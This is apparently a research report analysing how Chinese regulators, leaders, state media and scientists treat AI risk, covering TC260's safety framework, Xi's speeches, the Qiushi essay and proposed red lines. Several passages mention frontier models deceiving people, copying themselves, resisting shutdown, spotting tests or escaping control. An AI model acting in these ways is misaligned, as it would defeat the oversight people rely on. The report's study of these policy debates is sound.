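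The Chinese drafters take seriously both the danger of AI escaping human control and the danger of it escaping the order of state and society, and they describe both at length. OhmyNews therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it concludes that Americans see the first danger and China the second. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, gives a better description in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, saying that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

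The Framework doesn't make clear which risks take priority, and version 2.0 covers nearly thirty without ranking them. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main concern of China's binding rules. The general principles of version 3.0 make innovation and development the "first priority", but on catastrophic risks they include only a promise to actively study guidelines that countries could agree on.

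### From the Framework to standards

TC260 divides its subjects among working groups, and by spring 2026 it had one for AI safety, WG9. OhmyNews describes a path from the Framework to national standards, then to rules for each sector, and finally to how individual companies grade their systems. Industry associations can also write their own standards, which sometimes become national ones.

In January 2025, four months after the first version and before WG9 existed, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

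TC260's January 2026 draft guide on using AI safely lists 22 organisations as drafters. They include data or research centres serving the broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergency authorities; two large state banks; and technology companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Kuaishou and Ant Group. The document is a "practice guide", a technical document that ranks below a standard. But the list suggests that sector bodies are already preparing to adapt general advice to their own fields, as the 2025 version of the framework recommended.

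The next table compares subjects in the Framework with the technical and legal work on them.

| Subject | What officials did |
|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made content | Mandatory standard in force since September 2025 |
| Grading of risks | Call for drafters ten days after 2.0 |
| Emergency response | Guide to serious incidents one week after 2.0 |
| Agents | Joint opinions in May 2026; approval of work on a mandatory standard in July |
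| Deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown | No test with a pass mark in the 2025 standard for chatbots; proposed export ban on AI that is good at copying itself |

Labels are the only subject here to have reached a binding standard, but this is weak evidence that the Framework was the cause, because the 2022 deepfake rules already required them. For agents, too, TC260's long report and the approval of work on the mandatory standard both came before the appendix. In these cases TC260 was collecting work that was already under way.

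The emergency guide is a better test, because TC260 issued it just after warning of a sudden leap in intelligence. Concordia AI found that the guide didn't deal explicitly with frontier risks. By 2025 the chatbot requirements, which companies need for filing, had also lost their sentence on deceptive and self-copying AI, even though the warnings in the voluntary framework had grown longer.

### What a voluntary text reveals about intent

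The Framework may serve China's diplomacy as well as prepare for regulation. A document that shows China taking AI risk seriously is useful to its diplomats even if no rule follows. TC260 wrote the first version partly to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it publishes an official English translation of every version. The day after version 3.0 came out, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited it while answering questions about American researchers' warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

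Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. The first version led to work on Chinese standards. TC260 released the second at the CAC's cybersecurity week, a week before the United Nations General Assembly met, and China used the UN meetings to present a different initiative. Their argument is convincing for 2.0, and 3.0's nine pages on administering agents are also much more useful to a Chinese company than to a foreign diplomat.

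The CAC may also be trying to protect its position within the government. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence through TC260 while other bodies were taking larger roles. An agency with this aim would want to cover every subject that might become important, including loss of control, before another agency claimed it, which could explain why the list keeps growing without a ranking. The technical work is real even if this is one of the motives.

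Hong Yanqing, the legal scholar who also advised on the companion rules, considered the extreme risks one of the most important additions to 2.0 because they brought existential danger into policymaking. Hong belongs to TC260, so he was assessing his own committee's work. A major state-affiliated think tank was less worried. According to the 24th issue of AI Safety in China, it accepted that general AI could escape control but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority for governance because loss of control seemed unlikely in the near term.

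An interview in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, describes AI safety as having risen much higher on the government's agenda, partly because groups inside China had raised it and partly because the technology had advanced. It also says officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". The preface and boxes of version 3.0, published four months later, show that the drafters had become more concerned, but they are weaker evidence about the leaders who would have to approve a law.

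A standard that required developers to test frontier models for deception or resistance to shutdown, and barred the release of models that failed, would be much better evidence of intent. China may lack such a standard for technical as well as political reasons. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that China still urgently needed routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. These are easier to test than whether a model is hiding its abilities, and Sheehan and Singer note that methods for measuring AI safety are still immature everywhere.

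## What leaders, officials and state media say about AI risk

TC260 could describe an AI that escapes human control without committing anyone to act. Such words matter more when leaders use them, because officials copy leaders' set phrases into plans and rules, as they did with Xi's wording from April 2025. A new phrase can therefore be an early sign of a policy change, but it can also be a slogan that each ministry interprets to suit its own work.

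How much a phrase matters also depends on who used it and where. A decision of the Party's Central Committee guides the whole party-state, and Xi's remarks to the Politburo carry almost as much authority. Xi's speeches to foreign guests, ministers' signed articles and essays in Party journals are not orders, but they show what the leadership approves of or at least tolerates. Newspaper editorials and the advice of expert committees matter less.

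### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

At the Politburo's "collective study sessions", an expert lectures to the leaders and Xi gives a speech, which state media summarise. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured at the October 2018 session, which was about AI. Sheehan said in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024) that this was still the only full session on AI alone.

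Xi asked for more work on identifying and preventing AI's potential risks, to protect the people's interests and national security and keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Leaders repeated that phrase for years. As Sheehan argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), the context suggested they meant national security and China's control over the technology more than the systems' technical safety. Officials also use "controllable" for chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. People's Daily quoted Xi's remarks again in June 2026, in an article that began by calling AI a key variable in national security.

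MOST's expert committee was more specific. In June 2019 it issued eight principles, which called for AI systems that are transparent, reliable and hard to tamper with, and for continuing research on the risks of future, more advanced AI. The committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, issued in September 2021, included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". That clause ends a sentence about people's rights to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with it and stop the system at any time. The norm would therefore rule out an app with no off switch as well as a model that disabled its own shutdown script.

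Sheehan regards the 2021 clause as the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering policy, though it was only soft law from a single ministry's committee. Almost the same words appeared two years later in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan told Colville that before ChatGPT, MOST was the only part of the government that referred explicitly to losing control of AI. Until mid-2023 the rest of the government treated AI regulation as a way of managing public opinion and left it largely to the CAC.

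### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of economic and social policy about once every five years. The official English version of its decision calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Central Committee didn't say which dangers it meant or describe the system.

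Sheehan therefore looked at the neighbouring clauses. The AI clause is in the decision's long section on national security, in a subsection on public security governance that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats. Brief remarks on content made with generative AI are in a different section. Sheehan concluded that the leaders were thinking of large threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and that the clause was certainly not about what chatbots say.

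That is good evidence of how much harm the leaders had in mind, but weaker evidence of what they thought might cause it. The AI clause comes directly after one on strengthening cybersecurity, so it could refer to a criminal using AI to shut down a power grid as easily as to a model escaping its developers' control.

An explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention extreme risks. A later opinion article in People's Daily came much closer to discussing them, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Sheehan thought the Party planned to act on large-scale risks but had not made clear which ones.

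In April 2025, at a second Politburo study session on AI, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also risks and challenges 前所未遇, "never encountered before". He told officials to speed up work on laws and ethical rules and to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Central Committee had used very similar terms for biological threats in 2024, which supports Sheehan's view that the leaders had begun to put AI in the same category as epidemics and disasters. But Xi named no particular danger, and most of the speech was about Chinese self-reliance in chips and software and putting AI to use.

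### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance, in that order (Xi, 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*). On risk, he asked countries to take AI's "inherent and derivative" risks seriously, using TC260's names for two of its three groups of risks. He said countries should build systems of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

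The list of systems is nearly the same as in April 2025, but that version ended with the aim of making AI "safe, reliable and controllable". In Shanghai, Xi used that phrase only for what China does at home, and spoke of human control when describing what all countries should do. The stronger wording was therefore for an international audience, at least until TC260 used it in the Framework that September.

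Near the end, Xi went a little further and said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures against 失控 ("loss of control"). He did not explain how an AI might get out of control or what measures would prevent it.

Xi also asked countries to oppose both stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. The Chinese text uses the same word, *anquan*, here and in the passage on human control. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), heads the whole point with the phrase "secure and controllable".

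State media then explained the passage in several ways. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), published two days after the speech, gave biased algorithms, information cocoons and data abuse as examples of the dangers, and said China wants to stop AI from getting out of control and harming human welfare. Its examples of what China has done about this were the revised Cybersecurity Law, the rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and ethics and safety standards. Most of these regulate online services and what they produce, and none requires a developer to show that people can stop a powerful model.

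An article from a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster, which HK01 reprinted, gave an even looser interpretation. It answered Xi's question of how to ensure safety when algorithms help make decisions by arguing for openness. It quoted his sentence against stretching the concept of national security but left out the one on human control. Its main example was Chile's power grid, which uses a Chinese "digital brain". In the article, safety meant that other countries should keep buying Chinese technology and test it with China.

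### Chen Yixin's six risks

State security minister Chen Yixin published a long signed article on 13 September 2026 on the WeChat account of China Cyberspace, a magazine that the CAC oversees. According to etnet, it also appeared in the magazine's eighth issue of the year. Chen reviewed Xi's remarks on AI and then listed six risks. Lianhe Zaobao summarised the risks, and the financial site JRJ quoted more of the article in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

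- Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to produce rumours cheaply and wage "cognitive warfare" on China.
- Cyberattacks: Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in which AI finds software flaws in bulk and attacks other AI automatically.
- Espionage: foreign agencies use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
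- Monopoly: certain countries use export controls, technical standards and closed systems to hold others back.
- Social order: opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
- War: AI is becoming a "key role" on the battlefield, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

People cause nearly all the harm on this list, and in most cases they are foreigners. None of the six items is an AI that acts against human intentions on its own. Chen's remedies fit the list and include stronger Party leadership, a supervision platform for AI security, regular guides on prevention, and more research on chips and basic software.

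Foreign commentators took the article as a statement of the Party's real priorities. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke noted that Chen did not mention human extinction and put damage to social stability first. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, a French translation and commentary, Halter (2026) argued that the Party worries most about how AI could affect its control of the political process.

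The article is weaker evidence of the whole leadership's views than these readings suggest. Chen's ministry catches spies and fights subversion, so its minister would probably list foreign propaganda and espionage near the top whatever his colleagues thought. Less than two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong of the CAC had given the warning about frontier models escaping, and TC260 published version 3.0 of the Framework the day after Chen's article. The agencies didn't contradict each other, but each described the danger closest to its own work.

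### The reply to American calls to slow down

Chen's article came out as leading figures in American AI, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, were calling for slower development of the most powerful models. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade.

Chinese state media were hostile to the proposal. In a 13 September editorial quoted by Reuters, the Global Times described Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI and protecting an American monopoly. The next day, China Daily called the three companies' statements a "coordinated play" and compared their plan to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering" and vicious competition would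 serve no one's interests.

In the passages Reuters quotes, the editorial writers attacked the Americans' motives and the exclusion of China, but didn't argue that advanced AI was safe. Global Times warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control" worldwide. The writers offered no other way to slow development, and the Chinese government was then pushing to bring AI into every industry.

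Guo sounded much milder on 15 September, saying that the fast pace of AI made it more important to develop the technology for good, calibrate regulation, and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (ETV Bharat). This follows the closing passage of Xi's Shanghai speech almost clause by clause, so the ministry had returned to the approved text rather than announcing a new position. Beijing also had good diplomatic reasons for a calmer tone. President Trump had just dismissed the American warnings as a scam, which gave China a chance to look more responsible than the United States, and Xi was expected to visit the United States later that month.

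Only seven months earlier, in February 2026, the official newspaper People's Daily (2026) had published an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng said that training on human feedback, today's main method of teaching models human values, would probably fail with a superintelligent system. He argued that it was better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to lead humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. The newspaper's commentator, Peng Fei, asked about loss of control and accused some developed countries of pressing the accelerator to the floor. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English under the heading "Better slow than sorry".

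State media seem willing to print the case for caution when it puts no special burden on China, which makes the two episodes less contradictory than they look. Zeng wanted an international body and held that rich, technologically advanced countries had a particular duty to avoid reckless development. That would slow American companies at least as much as Chinese ones. Amodei, Altman and Musk run American companies, and Chinese editors suspected that any slowdown the three men designed would preserve the American lead. Zeng's interview was also one scientist's opinion, and printing it did not commit the Party to anything.

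### The Qiushi essay

The strongest warning appeared in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay published on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Central Committee's theory journal. Party publications often print collective work under pen names, and Qing Yuan may be such a name.

Qing's subject is global governance, and the warning comes in a long paragraph on risks that cross borders. It covers deepfakes and biased algorithms, then automated attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities during 2026, then autonomous weapons. Qing then makes a claim he or she calls more alarming, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

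Qing lists the warning last among the risks but introduces it with 更令人警惕的是 ("even more alarming"), which ranks it above the others. Qing also presents part of it as current, writing elsewhere in the essay that the most advanced agents already display "continuous self-evolution" and that traditional ways of evaluating technology can't predict the limits of their abilities. TC260 had made much the same claims in a technical framework in September, but Qiushi's readers are Party officials, most of whom would not read such a document.

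The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning about human survival, and none of them would address that danger soon. Qing repeats Xi's words on monitoring, early warning and human control, and calls for safety red lines without naming any. Qing also says countries should leave room for industry to experiment, and should start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. The essay lists joint risk assessment and control of military AI among the areas where rivalry between the great powers has made progress difficult.

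Qing argues that AI's risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone, so governance should go through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai. The danger of human extinction strengthens that argument, as do cyberattacks and deepfakes, which is part of the reason Qing mentions it. Qing also blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. Diplomatic usefulness alone is a poor explanation for the passage, though, because Qing could have made the same case without mentioning extinction, and was writing in a Chinese-language journal that few foreigners read.

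Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. On 27 November, Qiushi's website republished the part of the essay on challenges as a separate article, with the sentence on human survival unchanged and the proposals left out. People's Daily took a more familiar line on 1 December. An article on its theory page opened by calling safe and controllable AI an increasingly important condition for "high-quality development", the Party's term for better economic growth (People's Daily).

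### The dispute over what officials mean

Sheehan and the China Media Project disagree about how to interpret this record. Sheehan said in 2024 that officials had mostly meant ideological and political security when they spoke of AI and *anquan*, but that a newer use, closer to the Western idea of catastrophic risk, had begun to appear. Colville replied for the China Media Project in 2025 that the convergence with Western thinking was largely imagined and that political control still came first.

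The table compares the main texts by rank and by what they contain.

| Text | Rank | First danger named | Strongest words on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study session, October 2018 | Xi to the Politburo | None in particular | "Controllable" |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Central Committee | None in particular | None |
| Study session, April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | None in particular | "Controllable" |
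| Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Xi to an international audience | Misuse | Measures to prevent "loss of control" |
| Chen's article, September 2026 | Minister | Threats to political security | None among the six risks |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Party journal | Deepfakes and biased algorithms | AI might threaten human survival |

The texts with the strongest instructions to officials are the vaguest, and the only one that mentions human survival contains no instructions. Sheehan's case therefore depends on leaders already having meant, in 2024 and 2025, something like what Qing spelled out in 2026. That is plausible, because the later texts build on the earlier ones and often reuse their words. But a ministry could treat "controllable" AI as a matter of censorship or Chinese-made chips without disobeying anything Xi said to the Politburo.

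The Third Plenum clause is the strongest evidence against the China Media Project's reading that *anquan* chiefly means political control. If it meant that in the clause, the Central Committee would hardly have put it beside food poisoning and epidemics and dealt with AI-made content elsewhere. The Qiushi essay also counts against this reading, because it raises the risk of a model whose goals diverge from people's, which has nothing to do with Taiwan or the Party's image. The China Media Project wrote before both the essay and Xi's speech, so it had less contrary evidence to account for.

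Chen's article fits the China Media Project's account much better, because it puts political security first and treats deepfakes as the enemy's main tool. Deepfakes also come at the top of an article whose title calls for an AI *anquan* barrier, which undermines Sheehan's 2024 remark to Colville that they would not fall under "AI safety" as policy documents were starting to use the term. Qing uses the same word for deepfakes and human extinction in a single paragraph. Officials have added a new meaning to *anquan* and kept all the old ones. Even Chen has concerns beyond politics, since the second risk on the list is a real technical change in what hacking models can do.

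Neither reading explains why these texts so often discuss rivalry with the United States. Xi's complaint about stretching the concept of national security, Chen's fourth risk and Qing's attack on export controls all concern access to technology. Sheehan does take this into account, writing in 2024 that Chinese leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind as about safety.

The China Media Project examined the chatbot standard, but its best evidence comes from asking three Chinese models an ordinary question in English about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and answered with stock statements about the government's efforts to protect ethnic traditions. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but promoted the government's own. In the sample test questions that accompany the standard, efforts to preserve Uyghur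 culture count as undermining national unity.

Asking three models one question can't show how Chinese chatbots behave in general, but the result is what one would expect from the filing rules the CAC already enforces. Sheehan was writing about a concern that had only recently reached the top leaders, and Chinese entrepreneurs had told him in 2024 that officials were still constantly testing their models and adjusting what counted as unacceptable. Both accounts can be true if the leadership has become worried about extreme risks while the agency that tests models still tests mainly for political content.

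It is much harder to tell how worried the leaders are. When asked what the Party's top officials understood about AI, Sheehan said "we don't really know" and suggested looking at which scientists they listen to.

The China Media Project also argues that Chinese rules requiring chatbots to repeat the Party's line contribute to one of the dangers that AI safety is supposed to prevent. It cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts among AI's catastrophic risks that it could help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. By that definition, the rules would add to the danger even if China's leaders were sincere about keeping AI under human control, because the Party would be in control of it.

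## What scientists and policy advisers say and publish, and what surveys find

Sheehan suggested looking at the scientists whom China's leaders listen to. One of them is Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018 and in 2021 co-wrote a paper on how to keep a very advanced AI from causing a disaster. Several of China's best-known computer scientists and policy scholars have since given similar warnings, while others think the danger is remote.

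### Gao Wen's paper on general AI

In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), Liu, Gao and colleagues define general AI as a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour, and they expect it to have its own consciousness and values. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper through a consulting project on AI *anquan* and technological self-reliance, so it was policy advice as well as research.

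The paper begins with ordinary engineering problems. If people can't see why a model reached its answer, they can't be sure that nothing has interfered with it. Software and hardware also fail, and the paper cites a European rocket that was lost because a number was too long for the hardware. The paper's more unusual argument is about an AI that improves itself. People can control the first version, but it might then design its own rules for improvement, work much faster than human engineers and speed up with each round until it was far beyond human understanding.

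The authors doubt that testing would give enough warning. A weak system obeys because people can control it, so its good behaviour in early tests is poor evidence of what it will do once it is stronger than people. TC260 raised much the same problem in 2026, when it described models that can tell they are being tested.

In the conclusion, the authors write that if there is an intelligence explosion, the "default result" will "inevitably be catastrophic", in Sheehan's translation. They give no date or probability for the explosion, and they think people could avoid the default result by setting the right starting conditions.

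For the research stage they recommend models that people can interpret, explicit rules against particular actions, monitoring that can interrupt a system, and common safety standards. For later stages they borrow from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and consider four ways to shape what an AI wants:

- People could specify its rules or goals directly, but an AI told to keep people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles.
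- They could give it limited ambitions, so that it keeps to a narrow task by choice.
- They could start with a well-motivated system and make it more capable, though its motives might not survive the change.
- They could give it a procedure for working out the right standards itself.

The paper names uncontrollable consciousness as a main source of danger, yet it recommends exploring methods that would let a general AI "produce autonomous consciousness" as people do. Rules against single actions give limited protection against a system that can cause harm through a series of permitted steps.

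Sheehan notes that researchers abroad had long debated these ideas and thinks the paper matters mainly because of Gao's standing. The authors complained that Chinese academics and companies focused on developing AI and rarely paid attention to the safety of general AI.

### Warnings from other scientists

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. In 2004 he returned to China to set up an elite undergraduate class, whose graduates founded leading AI start-ups. He began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently after ChatGPT was released.

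At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He gave two possible causes, the nature of the machines and malicious people. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote the speech in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. According to MIRI, Yao warned a year later that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

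Zeng Yi, the scientist who argued in People's Daily for slowing down, has made that case since at least 2023. That year Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Zeng also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 interview Zeng said a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants.

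In October 2023 Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, released a paper with Yao and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper, later published in Science, warned that unchecked AI progress could end in human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue was also the lead drafter of a 2024 report that described AI safety as a global public good. Its reasoning was that every country benefits when a dangerous system is made safer, so governments should pay for risk tests and other safety tools and share them widely.

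Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now a dean at Tsinghua, has supported a smaller minimum for safety spending. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists him among three technology leaders who made non-binding proposals to devote a minimum share of staff or money, between 10 and 20 percent, to safety. The others were the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. All three had run or founded technology companies or laboratories, so support for a minimum extended beyond university ethicists.

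In July 2024 Zhou Bowen, making a first public appearance as director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for an urgent shift of AI research towards safety. The laboratory publishes more technical safety research than most Chinese institutions, and it co-wrote the report on public goods. At Concordia AI's forum during the same conference, Zhou, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Gao and Bengio discussed the limits of current safety methods.

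### The International Dialogues and their red lines

Yao is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, private meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. The first took place in Oxford in October 2023 and the second in Beijing in March 2024. By mid-2025 the group had issued three statements.

In Beijing the participants agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross:

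- copying or improving itself autonomously;
- seeking power;
- helping people to develop weapons;
- carrying out cyberattacks;
- deceiving people.

The first two meetings also recommended that governments register models above a certain level of capability and that at least a third of AI research funding go to safety and governance. The Chinese signatories included Xue, leaders of BAAI, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua. The two from companies were Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, who signed in a personal capacity.

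Some of the five lines are easier to check than others. A laboratory can give a model access to a computer network and see whether it copies itself. Deception is harder to test for, because the tester must first know what the model "believes" or is trying to achieve. Power-seeking is difficult even to define for a system that needs permissions to do legitimate work. A ban on autonomous improvement might also cover AI that helps its developers write code, depending on how much of the work a person must still do.

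Some of the same dangers later appeared in official texts, including the proposed export ban on AI that is good at copying itself. But the phrase "red lines" was in official use before the Beijing meeting, so it did not originate in the Beijing statement. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 about red lines that AI must not cross, in order to avoid existential risks. Li may have picked up the idea from the first dialogue, from his own advisers or from the wider debate abroad.

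### Scientists who doubt the danger

Liu, Gao and colleagues began their paper by acknowledging that Chinese scientists disagreed about general AI. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, argued in 2018 that existing methods were fundamentally flawed because they lacked understanding, and that real AI was still far away. Xu Zongben, a mathematician, thought in 2020 that autonomous intelligence needed decades more work on essentially mathematical problems. Both views implied that AI able to overpower people would require new discoveries.

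Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, had a different reason for not working on the problem. Zhou pointed out that progress had come from AI built for particular tasks and that mainstream researchers weren't aiming for general AI. Zhou advised against trying to build general AI at all because it might be dangerous. If everyone had followed that advice, most of the safety research would have been unnecessary. Huang Tiejun, one of Gao's co-authors, replied that humanity couldn't stop at narrow AI because the evolution of intelligence was unstoppable.

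These exchanges all took place before the release of ChatGPT, which weakened the claim that progress came only from systems built for single tasks. A single chatbot model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, which meets part of the definition in Gao's paper. These models run on large artificial neural networks, whereas the paper predicted that general AI would run on machines modelled closely on the brain. The definition also requires consciousness, and whether the models have it remains disputed, but a model can disable a shutdown script without being conscious.

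Newer doubts concern timing and control. Despite the 2021 paper, Gao described general AI in July 2024 as a distant possibility. The two positions are consistent, since general AI could be both distant and disastrous, but they lead to different advice about how much to spend on it now. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority reasoned in a similar way. It also identified a more immediate problem when it tested AI models that write code and found that most had insufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

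Zeng told the Security Council that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so might take decades. If that is right, a government that waits until the danger is near will start too late. But if people can always limit an AI's computing power, money and access, as sceptics including many Chinese experts on agents argue, officials can deal with the problem as it develops. The two sides disagree less about whether loss of control would be terrible than about how early people would notice it and how long a solution would take.

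### From scientists to officials

Sheehan argues that academics in China have more influence on policy debates than their American counterparts, while company executives are less willing or able to shape public debate. Scholars fill the government's advisory bodies, and several of the people who warn about extreme risks serve on them.

| Person | Post | Links to government |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory | Lectured to the Politburo in 2018; sits on several high-level science advisory bodies |
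| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Chaired MOST's expert committee on AI governance; advises the State Council |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of the same MOST committee; heads Beijing's municipal AI safety institute |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chairs TC260's working group on AI safety |
| Fu Ying | Head of a security studies centre at Tsinghua | Former vice foreign minister |

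Scientists have also raised the subject with Party audiences. In late 2023 Gao wrote for two newspapers, one under the Central Party School and the other under the Party's Publicity Department, and mentioned the risk that general AI could lead to human extinction. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, raised loss of control in a speech to delegates of the national political advisory body. He proposed building a "heart" into the machine, meaning a system of values that matched human ones. In January 2024 a researcher at the State Council's think tank wrote about the danger that AI could help people misuse biology.

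Zhou Bowen probably has the most direct route to influencing actual rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that when the TC260 group first met, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The group's vice-chairs include people from CNCERT, CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The committee's priorities for 2026, published four days after the meeting, included grading AI applications, companion services, agents and safety guardrails. Most of these concern products already on the market, so although Zhou's appointment has given a scientist worried about frontier AI a say over standards, frontier risks are not yet the group's main work.

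Zeng and Xue also work through the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. An expert group there proposed a UN-centred framework for governing frontier AI risks, with cross-border tests, early warning and emergency response. Zeng's institute, the computer maker Lenovo, a China Mobile think tank and a Brazilian university contributed to it, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts on a follow-up report, with Xue among the advisers (World Internet Conference, 2026).

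It is harder to show that these people changed any decision. Their public warnings in 2023 came shortly before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and Sheehan suggests that they led to it. However, Xue's committee had already called for human control over AI in 2021, with little visible effect on other ministries, and ChatGPT alarmed scientists and officials at the same time. The scientists probably supplied the vocabulary and some of the arguments, and ChatGPT gave officials a reason to listen.

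### How advisers built CnAISDA

The clearest result of the scientists' efforts is the China AI Safety and Development Association. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. This gave Chinese advisers a model to follow and made them worry that China would have no one to send to the institutes' meetings. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it.

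Various groups then tried to become that institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent the Chinese counterpart. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June and later led the Beijing municipal institute. In September, a slide in his United Nations speech mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". There was no official announcement for months.

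Foreign researchers were meanwhile trying to work out which Chinese bodies to talk to. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) compared the functions of Chinese bodies with those of the British and American institutes. They recommended CAICT for evaluations, TC260 for standards, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, and BAAI and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue leads, for international cooperation. All of these except TC260, which already had its own official role, later joined the new association.

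The association debuted in February 2025 at an event in Paris during the AI Action Summit, though MIRI dates its founding to June 2025. Tsinghua is its central member, and its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. The other members include the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under MIIT that has done little on frontier AI. Singer and colleagues suspect it is there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development interests. By combining existing institutions, the government avoided choosing among the rival groups.

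| | British and American institutes | CnAISDA in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government bodies | Network of existing institutions, with an unclear relation to government |
| Main work | Testing models, research, standards and foreign contacts | Representing China abroad and advising the government |
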